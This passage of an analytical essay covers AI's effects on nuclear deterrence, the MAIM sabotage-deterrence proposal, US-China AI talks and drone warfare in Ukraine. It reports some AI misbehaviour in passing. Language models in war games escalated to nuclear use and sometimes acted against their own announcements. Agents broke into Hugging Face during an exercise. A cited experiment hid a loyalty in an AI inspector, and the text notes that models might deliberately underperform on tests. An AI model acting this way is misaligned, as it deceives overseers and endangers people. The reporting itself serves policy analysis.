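Aschenbrenner goes further than most specialists. He writes that "the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", as Amadori and colleagues report. The best argument for his view is that an attacker could combine several methods without needing any of them to be perfect. If a first strike destroyed 95% of 1,000 warheads and a shield stopped 99% of the remaining 50, an average of 0.5 warheads would get through, though there would still be a 40% chance of at least one arriving.

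If each method were only 90% effective, ten warheads would arrive. The calculation also assumes that one failure doesn't cause another. In practice, a rival that received an early warning could move its trucks out of their garages, send its submarines to sea and launch its missiles at the same time.

AI is therefore unlikely to soon give the United States a safe way to disarm Russia. North Korea's much smaller force is more vulnerable, and China's is somewhere in between. An industrial explosion confined to one country could change this, but the rival would probably notice the new factories, satellites and sensors before they were ready.

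### Why belief matters

A state may act as soon as it thinks its deterrent is in danger, even if it is wrong. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND argued that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do.

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence agency, used a computer model to score Soviet power as a percentage of American power. A declassified 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisers says that Soviet officials considered a score of 60 safe and 40 dangerous. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Although the Soviet Union then had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads, its leaders were seriously worried about a surprise attack, and its spies were looking for signs of one.

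A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent could build more weapons. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered underwater drone, as a response to American missile defences. The United States had only 44 long-range interceptors, so Russia was mainly preparing for defences that might come later. The American Physical Society thinks building weapons as a precaution in this way is already producing a new arms race.

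It could also prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, before it loses any weapons. False alarms would then become much more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged within minutes that the report was false. A government that expected AI to leave even less time might let a computer judge such reports, or let more officers launch on their own authority.

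A state that is falling behind could also attack before its rival became too strong. A nuclear attack would be close to suicide while the rival could still retaliate, so preventive action would more probably start with smaller attacks, such as strikes on data centres. But leaders who thought they would lose their deterrent within months could accept risks that they would refuse today. A leading state might reduce this fear by convincing its rivals that it won't try to disarm them, but that would be difficult while it was building a national missile shield.

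### Language models in nuclear crises

If crises unfold faster, leaders may rely more on AI advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against each other as the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

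At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Attacks on the opponent's whole country were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none surrendered or fully gave way. Threats usually led the opponent to escalate further. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

The deadline result is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, which could leave leaders with hours instead of days to settle a crisis. But 21 games are a small sample, and no real lives were at stake. The simulation also sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and different instructions might have produced different behaviour. Newer models have since replaced the three that were tested.

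The study also didn't compare the models with people playing the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) made such a comparison, with more than 200 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. The models' simulated discussions also contained much less disagreement, which could matter in a real crisis, when a leader needs advisers who will object to a bad plan.

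### Arms control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is useful because it rejects fully automatic launch, but it provides no way to verify compliance. It also leaves governments free to use AI for warning and advice, so a person could formally make the decision while knowing only what the AI reported.

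New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and China was never a party to it. In May 2025, Russia and China jointly condemned Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, as deeply destabilising. A Congressional Research Service report in November 2026 raised the question of how the shield would affect arms control, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*.

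A treaty could cap space-based interceptors more easily than it could cap AI that searches for submarines, because other countries can count thousands of satellites in orbit but can't see whether a computer program has become better at recognising a submarine's engine. Governments could still agree to keep their anti-submarine forces out of certain waters, which would protect a rival's submarines even if the software improved.

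## The proposal to deter a race to superintelligence by sabotage

A state that expects a rival's AI to overcome its nuclear deterrent could attack the AI project before it produces the weapons to do so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a policy on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that any state that aggressively seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

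The proposal concerns projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival has reason to fear such a project whether or not its developers can control the result, because they may use an AI they control to dominate everyone else, and one they can't control may endanger everyone. Governments that disagree about how hard alignment is could therefore still agree that the project is a threat.

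### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM combines a prediction about how states will behave with advice about what they should do. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that any great power would try to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into permanent superiority. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They recommend that governments make the standoff safer by keeping the ability to sabotage, explaining what would provoke them, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that such measures could turn an impulse towards sabotage into a system of deterrence. The original paper says it does not advocate attacks.

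The recommendation depends on the prediction, because threatening sabotage is a bluff if no state would carry it out. The historical evidence for the prediction is mixed. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it. It also did not attack the Soviet programme in the late 1940s, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Today the United States and China could both answer an attack with nuclear weapons, so open strikes between them look less likely than the bombings of Iraq, Syria and Iran might suggest.

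### From spying to strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious actions that a state could take. The first is spying, since a state has to find a threatening project before it can stop it. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a model's training. If that fails, the state could use open cyberattacks to disable a data centre. After that, they list missile strikes on data centres, which they think would probably be unnecessary. Finally, the state could threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would turn the dispute into a general confrontation.

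The proposal's precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant around 2010. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Covert sabotage fits awkwardly into a theory of deterrence because it works best if the victim blames its own engineers, but a victim who suspects nothing has no reason to change its plans. States would have to make it well known that they are generally ready to sabotage, while hiding each operation.

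For the threat to deter, the rival must be able to notice a dangerous project in time and do enough damage to matter. The state running the project must believe this, and must believe that the rival would risk retaliation. It also needs some assurance that it won't be sabotaged if it holds back, because a government that expects sabotage either way has little reason not to race.

### When a rival would attack

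In its simplest form, the rival attacks when the loss it expects from letting the project succeed exceeds the cost it expects from attacking and from any retaliation. An attack may fail, so a slightly fuller version is

p × s × L > A + w × W

Here p is the chance that the project would succeed without interference, s is the proportion by which an attack reduces that chance, and L is what the rival would lose if the project succeeded. A is the direct loss from attacking, w is the chance that the attack leads to war, and W is the loss from a war.

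Suppose the rival would lose 100 units if the project succeeded and 200 units in a war. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

| Action | Reduces the project's chance of success by | Direct cost | Chance of war | Expected cost | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20% | 1 | 1% | 3 | 15% |
| Open cyberattack | 40% | 2 | 4% | 10 | 25% |
| Missile strike | 70% | 5 | 20% | 45 | 64% |

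An open cyberattack becomes a better choice than covert sabotage once p exceeds 35%. A missile strike is never the best choice here, because even if the project were certain to succeed, a strike would prevent 30 more units of loss than a cyberattack but cause 35 more.

That changes if the project's owner secures it against hackers and insiders, so that the rival could stop it only with missiles. The rival then tolerates any project with less than a 64% chance of success and attacks the rest, accepting a one-in-five risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if it depended only on missile threats. Better security at an AI company, which most people would consider responsible, could therefore make MAIM more dangerous.

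The rival also has to guess p. Suppose its spies think a new data centre is equally likely to house a superintelligence project with a 60% chance of success or an ordinary chatbot service. The average chance is 30%, so the best immediate choice is covert sabotage, with an expected net gain of 3 units. If the rival could wait until it knew which was true, it would leave a chatbot service alone but launch an open cyberattack on a superintelligence project, and its expected gain would be 7 units.

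Waiting is better for the rival unless a dangerous project would have more than a 57% chance of finishing first. Above that threshold, the rival does better by sabotaging the data centre immediately, even though half the time it would hit a harmless one. In an intelligence explosion, a project might go from the first warning signs to completion within weeks, which would give rivals more reason to act on poor evidence.

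### Can rivals see what is happening?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Large data centres are easy to see. With servers and cooling, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips use roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. But better software could sharply accelerate progress in existing data centres without using more electricity. Spies would also have fewer researchers to recruit.

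Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should expand their spying and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting. An AI inspector would examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project complied with the rules, so the project's owner would not have to reveal any secrets. This is a good answer in principle, but each side would have to trust the inspector, and Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that someone could easily hide a loyalty in it.

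The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published another critique, *Refining MAIM*, which gives its author's own views. It compares the proposal with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium, whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. According to the critique, Yudkowsky's call assumes that there is a level of progress which outsiders can detect and interrupt before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. MAIM needs the same assumption, and the critique looks for changes that would let the proposal meet the conditions for deterrence.

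### Where is the red line?

It is harder to tell when an AI project has become a threat than to recognise a nuclear missile in flight, because the project becomes threatening gradually. Fully automated AI research may be the clearest threshold, since it could start an intelligence explosion. But AI takes over research bit by bit, as Anthropic's figures show, and nobody has said what share of the work it would have to do to justify an attack. Outsiders also have to rely on a company's own account of that share. Waiting until research is fully automated might be too late, because the project could finish before anyone responded.

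Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from everyday uses of AI, and to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues also called for clearer deterrence. Some vagueness can help, since a government that doesn't know exactly what would provoke sabotage may be more cautious. But it may also provoke sabotage without realising, and a rival may hesitate to enforce a limit that it never stated.

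### Hardening, dispersal and delay

A state could bury its data centres or spread the work across many sites. According to the paper, building underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost into hundreds of billions of dollars. The site would still need electricity and staff, and a rival could attack before it opened.

Dispersal is harder to counter, because a rival would have to find and disrupt many smaller sites, some of which might also serve hospitals or banks. Moving data between distant sites slows training, but research by many AI agents working separately would slow much less. The paper's proposals for tracking AI chips would make hidden sites easier to find.

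Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet, and Iraq expanded its secret weapons programme after Israel bombed its reactor. An attack on a data centre destroys machines, but the researchers keep their knowledge, and copies of the model probably survive elsewhere. Whether a delay is enough depends on the size of the lead. A six-month delay would nearly eliminate a seven-month lead, so it might be all that China needed. A country two years behind would have to attack repeatedly, against an opponent that was better prepared each time.

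### Could sabotage start a war?

In a March 2025 commentary for RAND, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between MAIM and mutual assured destruction. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence can wait, because it threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas a state that relies on MAIM threatens prevention, so it has to act before the danger is certain and may lose the chance if it waits. Wildeford is also sceptical of the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

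"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a clear ladder of escalation and remote data centres would limit misunderstanding and casualties, and that cheaper methods would usually make missiles unnecessary. This is convincing for a single act of covert sabotage, but less so for a long campaign, in which each government might see the other's next intrusion as preparation for something worse.

MAIM can settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone, although a forum post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that it cannot. If a rival can see every project and would rather attack than let one succeed, the leader's best choice is to hold back, and neither side has reason to change course. But if monitoring is expensive or unreliable, the rival watches less closely when it expects restraint, which tempts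 the leader to race in secret. The equilibrium then usually involves some cheating and some attacks.

### Negotiated limits

*Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. States could also agree to slow down, for example by capping the computing power used in training, restricting automated research or limiting the yearly rise in AI capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would hold, because states couldn't verify it and would have strong reasons to cheat.

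But MAIM needs much of the same information. If spies can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, inspectors allowed into the building could probably do it better, and they could resolve a false alarm with a visit. MAIM's advantage is that it requires nobody's consent, so it could restrain a state that refused to sign a treaty. A treaty could also combine the two approaches, using inspections to detect violations and the threat of sabotage to deter them. It would still carry some of MAIM's risk of war, but each side would have better evidence before it acted.

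### What the United States and China have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House and the Chinese State Council described these commitments in almost the same words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference was that the White House used Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence".

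On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second statement is narrower and could leave room for autonomous weapons in smaller operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi only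 as saying that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China but also said that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this has little reason to accept a limit on its pace while ahead.

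The incident channel is the most useful of these agreements for preventing the kind of conflict envisaged under MAIM. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If stray American agents broke into a Chinese AI laboratory, the intrusion would look much like the early stages of sabotage. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, although a real saboteur would also call the intrusion an accident.

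VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo, who says each country would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week after Bessent's speech, public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

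Military contacts have made more visible progress. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. In early December, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi would soon meet for the fourth time that year. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He told a panel that China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

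Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, has since warned more publicly about loss of control. In an essay on 22 November, he wrote that he could hardly imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". If both governments shared that fear, a limit would look more attractive even to the country in the lead, because it would no longer expect winning the race to make it safe.

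### How states could verify a limit

Verification could start with chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track AI chips as they track nuclear weapons materials, by licensing sales and using built-in features that confirm a chip's location. But a treaty signed now would also have to deal with chips already smuggled into China, and nobody knows exactly how many there are.

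Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors could repeat small parts of a run to see whether the records matched the snapshots. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 1% of a country's declared chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To find undeclared chips, which sampling would miss, inspectors would also need satellite images, electricity records and protection for whistleblowers.

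A cap on large training runs is probably the easiest limit to verify, because such runs need many chips for a long time. Automated research is harder to detect, because AI agents running experiments may use the same chips as agents writing software for customers, and much of what distinguishes them is text that companies want to keep secret. A speed limit on capabilities would require both countries to accept the same tests, and to be confident that developers had submitted their best models and that the models had not deliberately underperformed. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could help the countries agree on tests, but confidence in the submissions and the results would require access to the companies' unreleased systems.

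## Drone warfare in Ukraine

A treaty that limited AI research would still leave armies free to put existing AI into cheap weapons. Russia and Ukraine are already doing this, in the fifth year of Russia's full-scale invasion. Their war is the best available evidence of what happens when weapons become cheap and partly automated, though most of the figures come from the two governments, which have reasons to exaggerate.

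### How much of the fighting drones do

The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by watching video from its camera. Ukraine's security council says the country can build more than 8 million a year, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, claims Russia can build over 15,000 a day, or about 5.5 million a year, which is about 30 times the 2023 level (Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország*, 2026).

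Shekhovtsov estimates in *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing* that drones now cause 70–80% of casualties on both sides. Ukraine's defence ministry says Ukrainian drones killed or seriously wounded 193,500 Russian soldiers between January and mid-July 2026, or about 30,000 a month (Hodunova, 2026, *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*). But Ukraine first turned to FPV drones in 2023 because it was short of artillery shells, so the drones probably cause many casualties that shells would otherwise have caused.

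### Who chooses the target

People still fly most of these drones by remote control. According to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, a single FPV strike takes three to six people, including the pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. Jamming the radio link can make a drone useless, so both armies control some drones through long fibre-optic cables and have added AI to others.

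The most common use of AI is automated final guidance. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the software keeps the drone heading towards it even if the radio link fails. The Kyiv Independent compares this to the focus tracking on a good camera and calls it "not exactly a technological revolution". But CSIS found that it raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. The hit rates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and the manufacturers have a commercial interest in reporting high rates.

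Drones with software that selects the target are much rarer. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that its operators had sent it to a petrol station, where its software picked the exact target (The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026)). This would make it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even though people chose the location.

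The evidence is fairly good but comes from one side. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that the Russian drones had no antennas for remote control. That alone would prove little, since a drone can also follow a programmed route, but specialists read an unencrypted computer module and found code for recognising objects such as propane tanks. The drone that killed the civilians hit the wall of a neighbouring building, so its software may not have worked well.

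Nobody has a reliable count of AI-guided drones. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the roughly two million it produced. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks the share is probably still small. *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything by itself, but later says that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems.

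Unreliable AI is one obstacle to autonomous drones. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian officer said that in battlefield tests AI often missed targets that human pilots could see. Russia has also repainted aircraft and put tyres on them to confuse image-recognition software. But jamming and a shortage of soldiers give both armies strong reasons to keep trying to make drones autonomous.

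### What it costs to stop a drone

A cheap weapon can exhaust a defender even if it rarely gets through. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends to mount it, so a ratio above 1 means the defender spends more.

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range drone that costs as little as $35,000, according to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026). An American Patriot missile used to shoot one down costs over $3 million, about 86 times as much. The newest Patriot missiles cost closer to $5 million.

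Ukraine has since built small drones that chase and destroy other drones. They cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, and President Volodymyr Zelensky has said they succeed over 60% of the time. At $4,000 per drone and a 60% success rate, Ukraine spends about $6,700 for each Shahed it stops, and the ratio falls to 0.19.

The success rate may be overstated. In February 2026 interceptor drones flew about 6,300 missions and destroyed just over 1,500 Russian drones, or one for every 4.2 missions. Each drone destroyed cost about $17,000 if every mission used up an interceptor, and less if some interceptors returned unused.

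| Attacking drone | Defence | Defender's cost per drone stopped | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed, $35,000 | Patriot missile, $3 million | $3 million | 86 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | NASAMS missile, $1 million | $1 million | 29 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | Interceptor drone, 60% success | $6,700 | 0.19 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | Interceptor drone, 4.2 flights per success | $17,000 | 0.48 |
| Molniya, $1,500 | Interceptor drone, 60% success | $6,700 | 4.4 |

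The last row shows that interceptor drones don't solve the problem for every target. Russia's Molniya, a simple front-line attack drone, cost about $1,500 in May 2026, so an interceptor drone is an expensive way to stop it. Ukraine says it brought down 91% of the 7,947 Molniya and Lancet drones that Russia launched in one week that autumn, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). Ukraine didn't break this figure down by method, so nobody outside its forces can calculate the cost.

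The ratios also leave out radar, crews and training. Delo.ua's *Реактивные "Шахеды" изменяют цену защиты* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a unit uses 200 interceptors at $10,000 each to destroy 100 drones, and spends $400,000 more on detection and crews. Each drone destroyed then costs $24,000. The ratios also exclude the damage a drone would have done. If a $35,000 drone is about to destroy a $10 million transformer, firing a Patriot at it saves money.

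### How attackers and defenders adapted

In 2022 Ukraine relied heavily on existing anti-aircraft missiles. It then used guns more, including the German-built Gepard, whose shells cost about €560 each. Interceptor drones went from prototype to mass production within months in 2025, and by February 2026 they accounted for over 70% of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv.

Russia responded with foam and plywood decoys, and with jet-powered Shaheds that leave less time to intercept them. In October 2026 Ukraine stopped 89% of ordinary Shaheds but only 66% of the jet-powered ones. By late November it was stopping 77% of the jet-powered drones, which then made up nearly 60% of the attacking drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Even so, 255 jet-powered drones got through or went unaccounted for in one week.

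Ukraine is developing faster interceptors and small missiles in response. One company offers a jet-powered interceptor for less than $10,000, and the government has set a maximum price of $20,000 for two new missiles. These weapons would cost several times as much as the earlier interceptors but far less than a Patriot missile.

Patriots remain essential against ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones can't catch. On 7 November Ukraine shot down only four of 36 ballistic missiles, and Zelensky blamed a shortage of Patriot missiles. Regardless of cost, each Patriot fired at a Shahed leaves Ukraine with one fewer to use against a much more destructive weapon.

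The United States faced a similar cost problem in the Red Sea, where its warships fired expensive missiles at much cheaper Houthi drones. Countries in the Middle East also compete with Ukraine for scarce interceptors. In UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026), Zelensky complains that the United States is giving them more help.

### Why drones also help defenders

Although drones make it easier to attack power stations, they make it harder to capture villages. Advancing soldiers have to leave cover, and drones can watch the ground for kilometres on either side of the front. Defenders can stay in bunkers and send drones against anyone who moves. Both armies therefore advance in small groups, and Shekhovtsov argues that this makes a strategic breakthrough almost impossible for either.

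Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, says Russian assault groups used to number in the dozens but now often consist of only a few people (UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026)). Ukraine's security council says Russian heavy vehicles can't move near the front without significant losses. A large column might once have broken through, but it is now a large target for drone pilots.

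In Ukraine's ground war, drones have favoured whoever could stay hidden, while in the air war the advantage has shifted within months as each side introduced new equipment. This suggests that MacAskill and Moorhouse were too general when they wrote in 2025 that drones may favour attackers because building a drone swarm is much cheaper than protecting against one.

### Is this a revolution in warfare?

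Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI research centre, says AI is already creating "a new paradigm of warfare", according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine’s defence AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (2026). He expects the side whose software can interpret the most data to win. *Defining Autonomy* similarly claims that the first country to build software that coordinates thousands of drones for autonomous warfare will have an advantage comparable to that of the first nuclear power.

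The war so far gives little support to the nuclear comparison. By the think tank's own account, Ukraine already has the better coordinating software, a system called Delta that even Russian military theorists admire. Delta has probably helped Ukraine hold out against a larger army, but it hasn't ended the war, whereas two atomic bombs helped end the Second World War.

Several political scientists have disputed that drones have revolutionized warfare. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues studied drone warfare in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They concluded that drones remained vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and did not make attack dominant. Stephen Biddle argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that tank losses in Ukraine were similar to those in the world wars, and that armies could still limit their losses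 by dispersing and using cover.

Both works appeared before Russia and Ukraine were building FPV drones by the million, so they contain little about the scale of today's drone warfare. But their point about adaptation has held up well. Drones have transformed how soldiers kill the enemy and supply their own side, and the result is a slow war of attrition similar to the fighting of 1916.

### Ten billion insect-sized drones

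*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers much smaller drones, each the size of a large beetle and carrying explosives, poison or a pathogen. At 16 cubic centimetres each, ten billion of them, more than one for every person on Earth, would occupy 160,000 cubic metres and fit inside a large aircraft hangar, which holds about 250,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that someone could potentially build such a force quickly and secretly.

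The calculation contains an error. A box measuring 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres has a volume of 32 cubic centimetres, so ten billion drones would need 320,000 cubic metres and would not fit in the hangar. Two hangars would be enough, so the error barely weakens the argument. A bigger problem is that storing the drones would be the easiest part of the attack.

Delivering the drones would be much harder. A 10-gram drone with a 3-gram battery storing 0.75 watt-hours could fly for about 22 minutes if it used 2 watts. At 5 metres a second, it would travel less than 7 kilometres, so the attacker would have to bring drones within that distance of nearly everyone on Earth before releasing them.

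Each drone would also have to find a person. Euromaidan Press reports that more computing power makes a drone heavier and drains its battery, leaving less room for sensors and explosives. A target that occupies only a few pixels is hard to recognise, and good thermal cameras are expensive. Strong wind, a net or a closed window might stop a drone as light as two sheets of paper.

Production is another limit. Russia and Ukraine claim they can together build about 13.5 million FPV drones a year. At that rate, ten billion would take about 740 years. Insect-sized drones would use less material but need much finer parts. Guidance modules for all ten billion would cost $500 billion, even at the lowest Ukrainian price of $50 each.

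An attacker with one drone per person also couldn't count on every drone to kill someone. If Ukraine built FPV drones at a rate of 8 million a year in the first half of 2026, it made about 22 for every Russian soldier it says its drones killed or seriously wounded. Many of those drones attacked vehicles or other equipment, but soldiers also hide from drones and jam them. Civilians caught by surprise would have less protection.

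An attack on a single city seems more plausible. A million of these drones would take up 32 cubic metres, about the volume of a small shipping container, and a lorry could bring them within range. In June 2025, Ukraine hid larger drones in lorries and launched them at Russian air bases.

### Armies limited by factories

An industrial explosion would ease the limit on production. Going from 13.5 million drones a year to ten billion takes nine or ten doublings, which would take about 24 years if output doubled every two and a half years, or about 19 months if it doubled every two months. The factories would also need enough metal, batteries and electricity.

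Drones that select their own targets would remove another limit, the supply of people to operate them. More drones still require more soldiers. Russia plans to expand its drone forces from 101,000 people to 165,500 by the end of 2026 and has cut pilot training from three months to two, according to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026), citing Ukrainian figures. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes guidance modules, hopes that full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100".

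Ground robots have begun to replace infantry too. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. People remotely controlled the robots in a comparable operation in December 2024, so an unmanned attack is not necessarily autonomous.

Governments have strong reasons to replace more soldiers with machines. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue its crew of two, which nobody would do for a drone. An army of machines could keep fighting without conscription or grieving families, which now help to limit how long a government can wage war. It would also remove the soldiers who might refuse to join a coup.

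China would probably gain most from a contest in mass production. Chinese companies supply Russia with drone motors, batteries, optics and microchips, often through intermediaries, although Beijing denies providing military technology (Forsal.pl's *7 milionów dronów. Rosja przygotowuje się do potężnej ofensywy* (2026)). China's lead in electricity and industrial robots would also help it build complete weapons. By contrast, the Pentagon recently ordered another 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company, about as many as Russia claims it can make in two hours.

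The United States has more money and better AI, and the Pentagon has requested roughly $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal year 2027. But US control of advanced chips may matter less for drones than for training AI. The computer in the Russian drones was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars and that Russia can buy through intermediaries.

A larger economy doesn't guarantee more drones. Russia's economy is nearly ten times the size of Ukraine's, yet Ukraine claims a greater capacity to build FPV drones. It has relied on foreign money and components to build them, and a smaller country that lacks factories might similarly rely on an ally's.

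## Claude Mythos Preview and the defence of software

Ukraine had to invent its defences against cheap drones while under attack. Software companies had slightly more warning when AI became good at finding flaws in code, because Anthropic withheld its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to a small group of organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. This programme, Project Glasswing, is a good test of whether defenders can use a head start.

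### What the model could do

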